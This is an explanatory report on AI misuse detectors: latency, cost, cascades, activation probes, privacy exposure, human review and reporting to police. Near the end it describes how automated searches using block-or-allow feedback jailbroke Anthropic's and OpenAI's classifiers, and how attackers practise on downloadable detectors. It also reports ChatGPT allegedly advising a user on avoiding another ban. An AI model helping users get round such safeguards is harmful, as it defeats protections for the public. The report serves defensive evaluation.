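A detector that follows the rule well is still of little use if its label comes too late or if it costs too much to run on enough traffic. A slow detector can keep a user waiting for a reply or a team waiting to act on an account.

A separate classifier can use a lot of computation without delaying the reply, because it can check the prompt on its own chips while the guarded model starts work. A detector that uses much less computation can still cause a delay. In their 2025 study of detectors that reuse the guarded model's computation, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's activations after an added question about harm. They estimated that the probe needs about 3% as much computation as the guarded model, compared with 25% for one of their separate classifiers. But the probe is the one that can delay the reply, because the guarded model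 has to process the extra question.

### Before, during or after the reply

A service that checks prompts can wait for the verdict before starting the guarded model, or run the two side by side. If they run side by side, the delay is only the time by which the detector finishes late:

added delay = max(0, d − t)

Here d is the detector's time and t is the time the guarded model needs before its first word. If t is 500 milliseconds, a detector that takes 60 milliseconds adds nothing, and one that takes 800 adds 300. Waiting for the verdict before starting the guarded model would add the full 60 or 800. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that waiting saves the cost of answering blocked requests, but a service that blocks one request in 2,000 saves very little this way.

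When a service checks a chatbot's replies, the delay depends more on how much text it holds back than on the detector's speed. A chatbot that generates 50 tokens a second needs ten seconds for a 500-token reply. If the service checks only the finished reply, the user sees nothing for ten seconds, even if the check takes 16 milliseconds. Checking and releasing the text in pieces of 50 tokens cuts the wait to about a second. Streaming classification adds no delay but may let some harmful text through.

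Repeated checks cost less if the detector can store its earlier results. Suppose a detector checks a 1,000-token prompt, then checks the conversation again after every 50 tokens of a 500-token reply. It processes 13,750 tokens if it starts from the beginning each time, but only 1,500 if it stores its earlier results. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this caching to make their exchange classifier affordable. Encoders have to start again whenever the text grows, so they lose part of their price advantage on streamed replies. A probe has the least delay because its score is available almost as soon as the guarded model produces each token, while a separate classifier is always at least one processing step behind.

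Labelling conversations afterwards adds no delay for users and lets the developer process many conversations together, which makes better use of the chips. Anthropic uses self-assessment in this setting, with a reported overhead of less than 2%. However, labelling afterwards delays enforcement. On the imagined service, each of the ten harmful accounts has ten harmful exchanges a day, and a nightly check could let all ten exchanges happen before anyone acts. That may be tolerable for spam, but not if a single reply could help someone make a weapon.

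### An encoder against seven judges

*Do Encoders Suffice?* is the most detailed comparison of small classifiers with judges. Jeon and colleagues trained two encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the majority votes of seven judges. The judges' agreement before filtering was only 0.23 (Fleiss' kappa). Two of them ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but had a kappa of 0.03 with each other, so much of the disagreement must have come from their instructions.

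For the test, the researchers took 1,400 prompts from two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, and sent them to four newer models using four styles of attack, which produced 42,899 usable replies. The table compares the encoders with the seven judges that supplied the training votes.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 79% | 74% | 0.77 |
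| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o mini) | 89% | 59% | 0.71 |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 51% | 78% | 0.62 |
| Encoder, 150 million parameters | 58% | 52% | 0.55 |
| Encoder, 400 million parameters | 85% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 34% | 44% | 0.39 |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 99% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 90% | 17% | 0.29 |

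Both encoders beat four of the seven judges on F1. The larger encoder caught more harm partly because it flagged more replies overall, 13.4% compared with 4.8%. The two encoders differed most on attacks that split a request into harmless-looking parts and then asked the model to combine the answers. The smaller encoder missed 51% of these and the larger one 12%, although both received only the final question and reply.

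These scores are an unreliable measure of how well the detectors judge replies, because the test labels describe the prompts. When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal still gets the prompt's harmful label, so a detector that correctly passes it is marked wrong. The published precision and recall also imply that only about 4.8% of the test cases counted as harmful, which is surprisingly low for two safety benchmarks. The AILuminate judge also had an advantage, because 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts came from its own benchmark.

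On a subset of cases where the judges largely agreed, the encoders' F1 scores rose to between 0.80 and 0.90. This suggests that unclear labels account for many of the encoders' errors. The higher scores don't help rank the encoders against the judges, because the judges' votes determined which cases stayed in the subset.

The researchers timed the encoders against only one of the judges, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. They ran all three models on a rented server with eight V100 chips, at $22.03 an hour. The costs below are based on that price and the models' speed in batches of eight.

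| Detector | Median time, one conversation at a time | Conversations per second, batches of eight | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million | 16 ms | 245 | $25 |
| Encoder, 400 million | 20 ms | 101 | $60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 917 ms | 1.3 | $4,700 |

At these prices, the imagined service would spend $250 a day on the smaller encoder or about $47,000 on Llama Guard 4. The gap depends heavily on the equipment and software. In batches of eight, Llama Guard 4 took 718 milliseconds per conversation on the V100 server. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 62 milliseconds per input for the same model and batch size. On a faster setup, the encoder's advantage would probably differ from the 187-fold difference in speed that Jeon and colleagues found.

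The Artificial Analysis benchmark, made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, comes closer to an equal comparison of speed. It covers specialised detectors, judges that accept a policy and general models with a short instruction. Each system classified 7,232 prompts for the accuracy scores and 450 for the timings. All ran on the same class of recent NVIDIA chip except OpenAI's moderation service, which the testers could reach only over the internet. NVIDIA made several of the detectors, though Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

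The benchmark timed the whole answer, including any written reasoning, with one request at a time, so its timings exclude queueing at busy hours. It tested only prompts, so the timings also exclude the delay from holding back a reply to check it. The paper recommends using latency and cost mainly to choose between detectors that are already accurate enough, unless a strict deadline, heavy traffic or a small device rules out the most accurate ones.

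### Reasoning without the wait

Written reasoning makes a judge slower and more expensive, because the model must write it all before giving the label. GuardReasoner, a judge with 8 billion parameters, writes about 269 tokens of reasoning per case and takes 792 milliseconds. At that speed, the imagined service's 10 million daily exchanges would need 2,200 hours of processing.

RealGuard, which Liu, Li and colleagues built from GuardReasoner, reasons without writing out its reasoning. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and reads that word back before continuing, but RealGuard uses the internal state directly as the next input. After each step, it calculates the probability that the reasoning is finished, and it gives its labels once this passes a threshold or the steps run out. The 8-billion-parameter version needs fewer than two steps on average and takes 57 milliseconds,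 which would reduce the 2,200 hours to about 158.

The model learns in three stages to reason without writing out its steps. GuardReasoner's written reasoning covers three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful. At each stage, the researchers replace the written reasoning for one more question with internal steps, until none is left.

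RealGuard's average F1 score was 84.9%, compared with 84.0% for GuardReasoner. Training the same starting model on labels alone gave 83.0%, compared with 85.0% for the full method, so the hidden reasoning seems to add about two points. Qwen3Guard, an ordinary detector that gives its labels directly, came close. It scored 84.5% under the more favourable of two ways of reading its labels, and took 64 milliseconds.

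A second small model can explain why RealGuard flagged an exchange in about a quarter of a second, and the service pays for this only when a reviewer requests it. A language model rated 88% of these explanations acceptable, but the paper also includes a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict, so reviewers still have to check the exchange.

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with 4 billion parameters that is trained on written reasoning but outputs only the user's intent, the category of harm and a safety label. Training on reasoning for every example reduced average F1 from 0.856 to 0.828, probably because the model came to depend on text that it would not write in use. Keeping the reasoning for all the borderline cases and half of the others gave an average F1 of 0.860.

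The developers then ran the model three times on each training example. They gave it extra worked solutions for the examples it always got wrong. For those it sometimes got right, they trained it to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. This raised its score to 0.878, above the 0.858 scored by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. They did not publish timings, but the model writes only three short labels, so it should be about as fast as other label-writing models of its size.

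RealGuard and DT-Guard both used benchmarks with a fixed definition of harm. Written reasoning helped much more in YuFeng-XGuard's tests of new rules, where it more than doubled one general model's recall. Neither RealGuard nor DT-Guard has shown a similar benefit on rules first supplied at run time. A developer with a stable policy can probably confine most of the reasoning to training, but one who keeps changing the policy may still have to wait for the judge to write it out.

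### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, every exchange incurs the first detector's cost, c₁, and a share f of exchanges also incurs the second's, c₂. The average cost per exchange is therefore:

C = c₁ + f × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, then C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of the spending, which is the figure the researchers report.

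Under this formula, halving the share of exchanges passed on would reduce the total cost by 12%, while halving the price of the first stage would reduce it by 38%. A nearly free probe is therefore an attractive first stage.

Average delay follows the same formula, but the average can mislead. Suppose the first check takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes 800, and the user waits for both. If the first check passes on 10% of exchanges, the average delay is 100 milliseconds, but 90% of exchanges are delayed by 20 milliseconds and the other 10% by 820. The longer delays may often fall on the same people, because false flags cluster on some users.

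A cascade also limits recall. The second detector can correct the first one's false alarms, but it never receives a harmful exchange that the first one passed as harmless. The recall of the whole system is:

R = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the first detector's recall, and r₂ is the second detector's recall on the harmful exchanges it receives. If r₁ is 95% and r₂ is 90%, the system catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges. Of the imagined service's 100 harmful exchanges a day, the first detector misses five, so even a perfect second detector could catch at most 95. With 90% recall, the second detector misses another nine or ten.

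Developers therefore set a low threshold for the first stage. Anthropic chose one at which the first classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. A low threshold passes more on to the second stage, but doubling that share from 10% to 20% would raise the cost of Anthropic's cascade by only 23%.

On a fixed test set, a cascade can be more accurate than its best detector alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this in some of their experiments and suggest it happens because the two stages make different mistakes. A harmless exchange is flagged only if both detectors are wrong, so the first stage can remove many of the second's false alarms while missing few harmful exchanges. They warn that the benefit may disappear when attackers look for inputs that get past the first stage.

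### Reusing the guarded model's computation

The 2025 study tried to make the first stage cheaper by reusing calculations that the guarded model already makes. The researchers trained probes and partly retrained models to recognise prompts about biological weapons, then compared these with separate classifiers of four sizes, which cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model. They checked only prompts, partly because most of the tokens a service processes are input.

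| Detector | Cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the prompt | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, highest running average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

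The costs of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative, because the true ones depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential. The low cost of probes is easy to confirm on an open model. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B as an example, with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

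Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement. The researchers tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, and the results differed no more than repeated runs of the same method did. The guarded model's representation of the prompt apparently already contained most of the information the detector needed.

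They also tested these detectors as the first stage of a cascade whose second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. The best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of accuracy. With a total budget of less than 5% of the large classifier's cost, the probe that uses the highest running average was the best first stage, because it leaves more of the budget for the second stage. With a budget of 5%, a probe that costs 0.1% leaves 4.9%, so it can pass on about one prompt in 20. The retrained layer is more accurate, but it leaves only 0.75%, enough to pass on about one prompt in 133.

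The researchers generated about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts from a fixed set of dangerous questions. The other 2,500 or so came from red-teamers attacking a different system, so nobody had tried to defeat these detectors directly. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the savings than for how well the detectors withstand deliberate evasion.

### Four generations at Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic had compared four complete systems. The table shows how much computing each one used relative to the first, what share of real traffic it refused, and what that share would mean on the imagined service.

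| System | Relative computing | Share refused | Refusals a day on the imagined service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The baseline of 100 is the computing used by the two old detectors, not by the guarded model. Anthropic had reported that its original classifiers added about 23% to the guarded model's computing. If the old detectors in this comparison added about the same, the newest system adds less than 1%.

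The exchange classifier cost more than the pair it replaced because a larger model now read the replies. The first cascade then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The cascade formula predicts 2.3, and the difference may come from rounding or from costs that the formula leaves out.

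The formula fits the last step much better. The new probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and uses almost no compute, so C falls from 0.433 to about 0.055, a factor of 7.9. The published figures fall by the same factor, from 27.8 to 3.5. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The probe remains useful there because its errors overlap less with the classifier's than a second classifier's errors would.

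Refusal rates did not always fall when cost did. The newest system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, though red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it at the lowest rate of the four systems. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original classifiers. The cascade cannot explain most of that improvement, because the old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic in these tests.

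### Other first stages at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it from the company's 2025 documents, starts with a fast classifier that decides whether content is related to biology and passes only related content to a more expensive check. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so this first stage can be small and still miss little.

The disadvantage is that f can't fall much below the topic's share of traffic. If 2% of the imagined service's exchanges concerned biology, the second stage would have to check about 200,000 a day, including students' homework. That may still be affordable. A topic filter would save much less for cyberattacks, because many people use AI models to write software and the filter would have to pass on a large part of their work.

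Google's published work deals with cyberattacks, and its first stage checks for harm directly. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompted judge. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. It consults the judge only for scores in between. This saves the cost of judging obvious attacks, but the probe can flag a prompt alone, whereas in Anthropic's first cascade the second classifier had to confirm every flag.

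Each detector's overall error was a weighted average of its error rates, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and nearly everyone affected by a false flag is innocent. The probe's overall error was 2.64%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, was 2.04%. The gap was wider on attacks rewritten as stories, where the judge missed 21% and the probe missed 42%.

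Consulting the judge for 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either detector alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat the judge at about a fiftieth of its cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, that means consulting the judge for about 2% of prompts, so the two results come from different threshold settings. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the savings are much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

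Gemini 2.5 Pro, the bigger and more expensive judge, had a higher error than Flash when each was used alone, and cascades that used Flash were better at every level of spending. Both models are now well out of date, but developers can still test a cheaper judge before assuming that the second stage needs their best model.

### What a human label costs

A three-minute human label, at $0.60 in wages, costs far more than an automated one, even using the slow timings for Llama Guard 4.

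| Detector | Cost per exchange | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million parameters | $0.000025 | 16 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, on the same server | $0.0047 | 0.9 seconds |
| Human reviewer | $0.60 | 3 minutes, plus the queue |

One human label costs as much as 24,000 labels from the encoder. The imagined service could use a detector with the same cost per label as the encoder, 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and send all 10,090 daily flags to human reviewers. The detector would then cost $250 a day and the reviewers about $6,050, or 96% of the spending, even though they would check only about one exchange in a thousand. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the first stage accounted for most of the cost.

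A cheaper first detector would therefore save almost nothing, but having a judge check its flags before the reviewers see them could save a lot. At Llama Guard 4's price, checking the 10,090 flags would cost $47. If the judge dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 1,090 would remain, and the reviewers' wages would fall to about $650. Each day, the service would save roughly $5,400 but miss four or five more harmful exchanges.

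Such a judge would be even more worthwhile if reviewers were paid more or conversations were longer. Human reviewers still could not check every suspicious chatbot reply before it is sent, because that would hold each one back for three minutes. The delay matters far less when the decision is whether to close an account.

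## Privacy exposure

Every detector has to read conversations, and detectors differ in how far they open those conversations to people or systems that would not otherwise see them. Four questions describe this exposure:

- Who or what reads the conversation?
- How much of it do they read?
- How long does anyone keep it?
- Who else may receive it?

Contracts with business customers tend to concentrate on the third question. Many regulated companies, for example, want zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the developer's systems analyse prompts and replies and then discard them, so the detector still reads all of them even though it stores none.

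A service may also delete a chat but keep a record that its author was flagged for fraud. That record may harm an innocent user more than the chat would have, because nobody can check the flag against the chat any more.

### A probe, an outside judge and a reviewer

| | Probe in the serving system | Judge hosted by another company | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what reads | Software that already handles the chat | A second company's systems, and perhaps its staff | A person |
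| How much | Every exchange | Whatever the service sends | Flagged exchanges, often with the history around them |
| How long | The score only, unless the service logs more | Depends on the second company's terms | Usually until the case and any appeal are over |
| Who else may receive it | Nobody new | The second company's suppliers, or a court | Colleagues, a reporting body or the police |

A probe exposes the least. It processes all 10 million of the imagined service's daily exchanges, but only as numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Self-assessment, in which Claude labels its own conversations, also doesn't show them to any additional person or model, but it does create a written assessment.

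Using an outside judge adds a second company, which can be a burden even if that company is trustworthy. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses told Anthropic that when they take on another "trusted data vendor", they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. A service can avoid this by running a judge with open weights, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, on its own machines. It can also send the judge only the exchanges that a first detector has flagged, about 10,000 a day instead of 10 million on the imagined service.

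Human reviewers read far fewer exchanges than classifiers or prompted judges do, but most users would mind a person reading theirs. An account with 20 exchanges a day produces 7,300 a year. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them and reviewers read every flagged exchange, they will read an average of about seven a year from each innocent user at that volume of use. False flags cluster by user, so many users would have no exchanges read, while a toxicologist might have hundreds read. A more accurate detector would protect privacy, since cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would bring the average below one a year.

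Privacy exposure depends as much on the amount of context reviewers open as on the number of flags. A reviewer who opens the last 30 days of a flagged account can see 600 exchanges instead of one. If reviewers did this for every account flagged on the imagined service, they would have access to nearly 6 million exchanges a day, almost all of them innocent. A service can limit this by showing the flagged exchange first and making reviewers record a reason before they open the rest.

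### Misuse that shows only in stored histories

A detector that checks each request without storing it can't connect the forty requests of the fraud campaign described earlier. Storing only the scores would not help much, because each request would score low. The system has to store the text, or at least a summary of it.

Anthropic's stated reason for ending zero data retention on its most capable models is that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Some cases involve credentials stolen from business customers, and a thief's requests may look suspicious only when compared with the customer's normal traffic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation described in Anthropic's September threat report. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations and used an AI agent that assigned attack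 tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

On 9 June 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention. Consumer plans did not change because Anthropic already kept those chats. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the new rule hard to accept. For example, a law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality can't easily let a supplier keep their documents for a month.

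### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. It entered public beta in November. The system works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and replies go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated monitoring reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs of stolen credentials.
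3. When it finds one, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates.

Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies keep a copy after the data reaches the customer's storage. Their staff can't review the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

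This is strong protection against curious or careless employees at the developer and against a thief who copies the developer's servers, but the conversations can still be read. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers choose where the data sits but still have to store it for Anthropic's systems to monitor. The monitoring software has to be able to decrypt the conversations, so the customer's keys are little help if that software has a fault. The protections are also optional, and customers turn on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately. A customer that chooses only the storage may not have ruled out human review at Anthropic.

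Exposure may even rise for the individual user. An employee who asks Claude about a medical problem on a work account now leaves the question in logs that the employer controls, and a security team may read it while investigating a flag. The design protects the customer's secrets from Anthropic but leaves the customer responsible for protecting employees' privacy within the company.

The review work also moves to the customer, who must now staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security. This makes sense because banks and drug companies already have people who are cleared to read privileged legal material or safety reports, and those people know which projects are genuine. But at an assumed false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer with 1% of the imagined service's traffic would receive about 100 false flags a day, or five hours of reading. Grouping flags into cases should reduce that.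 Anthropic has not published the system's actual false positive rate. A small security team may also be worse than Anthropic's specialists at judging a biology request, and it sees only its own company's cases.

The arrangement suits customers who are victims of misuse, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but if the customer itself is running the fraud, the warning goes to the people committing it. Anthropic restricts the system to eligible organisations, which presumably excludes most such customers, and the usual checks on individual requests can still block a harmful reply.

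OpenAI's version sends the warning to OpenAI instead of the customer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began testing with early customers in August. The system also looks for patterns across related interactions, and the data can stay on the customer's machines or be stored by OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or replies behind it. A dishonest customer can't simply ignore that signal. But because OpenAI can't check it by reading the conversation, and most signals may be false when harm is rare, OpenAI would usually have to ask the customer what happened before closing an account.

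### Images that few people may lawfully see

Child sexual abuse images are the extreme case, because even possessing them is a crime in most countries. A developer therefore can't hire ordinary labellers, publish a test set or let outside researchers check its results. OpenAI wrote in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that US law also prevents it from red-teaming its models with such material, even if simulated.

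Hash matching lets platforms find known images without anyone looking at them again. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms also need a classifier to find them.

One way to build the classifier without illegal images is to combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* notes that such combinations miss abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. OpenAI instead worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, to train and test its classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

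OpenAI (2026) released the classifier on 16 November with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier, so it is not impartial, but the card does contain unflattering results.

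Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. The signal was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image in the first group. They point out that other classifiers may be just as uneven, since their makers publish no such figures. Outsiders could not have discovered the gap because they are not allowed to hold the images.

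Precision is harder to measure than recall here. According to ROOST, OpenAI explains in the card that precision on a test set of images kept out of training can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Abuse is probably far more common in the test set than among ordinary uploads, which would likely explain the difference.

OpenAI therefore also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier raised an estimated 48% fewer flags while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right. The share of correct flags could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and reviewers would open far more innocent family photographs in the first case.

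Early partners supplied figures from their own reviewers. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures can't be compared directly as measures of precision, because a correct flag may not lead to a ban and the two companies have different users. Each platform therefore needs to measure precision on its own traffic, using the few people allowed to view the flagged material.

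OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, so a person remains part of the process. OpenAI said in 2025 that its own experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained staff on the responsible teams can see the material. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also limit what they share. Under OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, they send a hashed identifier for each user, a code that stays the same for one person but doesn't reveal a name. OpenAI can then trace repeated misuse to one user, and the developer is left to identify that person.

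### When a chat should go to the police

OpenAI reports every instance of child abuse images to NCMEC, including attempts to generate them, and bans the account. Deciding whether to report a threat of violence takes much more judgement, since most people who write about killing someone are writing fiction, venting or asking for help.

This judgement is now before the courts because of the shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia in February 2026. The province is suing OpenAI in California. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), it alleges that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack and failed to warn the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave tips on how to avoid another ban, which suggests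 that the attacker had already lost an account.

If the allegations are right, the detector worked and the failure came afterwards. A ban closes one account, but the person can open another, as OpenAI says some banned users try to do. The ban may also leave the company unable to see what that person writes next.

The obvious remedy, reporting more conversations, would expose more innocent users' chats to the police. If the imagined service sent all 10,090 daily flags to the police, fewer than one in a hundred would concern real harm. If one reviewer had to confirm each flag first, the 5% error rate assumed earlier would still leave about 500 mistaken reports a day. A second independent reviewer would cut that to about 25. Each extra reviewer exposes the conversation slightly more within the company but makes it less likely that an innocent person's chats reach the police.

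A developer could reserve this double reading for a small class of flags, such as those on messages that include a named target and either a date or a weapon. This restriction would miss people who never write such details down. But officers could act on the reports they received, which they could not do with thousands of vague ones.

British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Regulators and courts can therefore take an interest in conversations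 that a detector has flagged long after the developer has finished with them.

### Staff access and automated decisions

Developers' rules on staff access mostly let a person read only what software has already flagged. OpenAI's rule for child safety cases, Microsoft's staged review and Anthropic's nightly sorting of flagged accounts all work this way. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with fully automated review, nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations.

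Removing all human reviewers can create a legal problem, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

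Whether a ban is significant enough depends on what the user loses. Blocking one reply almost certainly isn't significant enough, and the 24-hour pause that OpenAI now imposes on ChatGPT users who look for child abuse material probably isn't either. Closing an account that someone uses for email or to run their business might well be.

A decision may still count as automated if a person approves whatever the software suggests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a harm score that reviewers nearly always follow.

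Human review of every ban would expose many more conversations than reviewing only appeals, and it would cost a great deal. At three minutes each, reviewing the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would have kept about 390 people busy every day, while reviewing the 398,000 appeals would have needed about 14. Reviewing only on appeal also means that people mainly read the chats of users who asked for a review, but it doesn't help users who don't know they can appeal or have given up on the service.

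## Exploitability

A detector's average error rate on a fixed test set describes how it handles people who are not trying to fool it. Exploitability is its error rate against someone who searches for its errors. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a detector misses 1% of harmful exchanges in English and 40% of those in a language that makes up 1% of the test set. Its average miss rate is:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

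An attacker who discovers that the detector is weak in one language will use that language every time, and the detector will miss 40% of those attempts. A larger test set with the same mix of languages would still give an average miss rate of about 1.4%.

A developer can instead measure how much effort it takes to get past a detector. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer might do this. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. By this measure, a detector that takes 100 hours to get past is better than one that takes two, even if both have the same average error rate.

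Five properties of a detector make the search for errors easier.

### Feedback after each attempt

When a detector blocks replies in real time, the attacker learns at once whether an attempt worked and can keep changing the input until it gets through. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much an attacker can achieve with this feedback. The institute ran an automated search against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using only the information of whether the classifier had blocked each input.

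The search found jailbreaks that worked against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, including on harmful questions not used in the search. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. But developing the method took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

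A prompted judge gives an attacker the same feedback if it blocks replies, which is one reason self-assessment did poorly when used to block them. Any detector that labels exchanges afterwards gives an attacker much less information. Human review usually happens afterwards, so the attacker may learn nothing until the account is closed.

A fast detector also speeds up the attacker's search. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of text. Jev took 0.7 seconds per decision, while five prompted judges took 4 to 24 seconds, and an automated search ran about eight times faster against Jev. The search got 5 of 50 harmful requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, but this difference could be due to chance.

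### A copy to practise on

An attacker with a copy of the detector can practise evading it without risking a ban. Anyone can download HaloGuard, Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Paid access to a detector can be almost as useful. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so a million attempts of 500 tokens each would cost $21. Its vendor also publishes a recommended set of questions, which an attacker can assume many customers use.

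An attacker needs both the model and the policy text to copy a prompted judge exactly, but the same model with a guessed policy may be close enough. A linear probe is harder to copy because it needs the guarded model's activations, which outsiders can obtain only if that model has open weights. An attacker can't copy a human reviewer, but leaked guidelines or a former employee could reveal what the team looks for.

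### Weights shared with the guarded model

The same jailbreak may mislead both the guarded model and a detector that uses its weights, which is O’Shei's objection to self-assessment.

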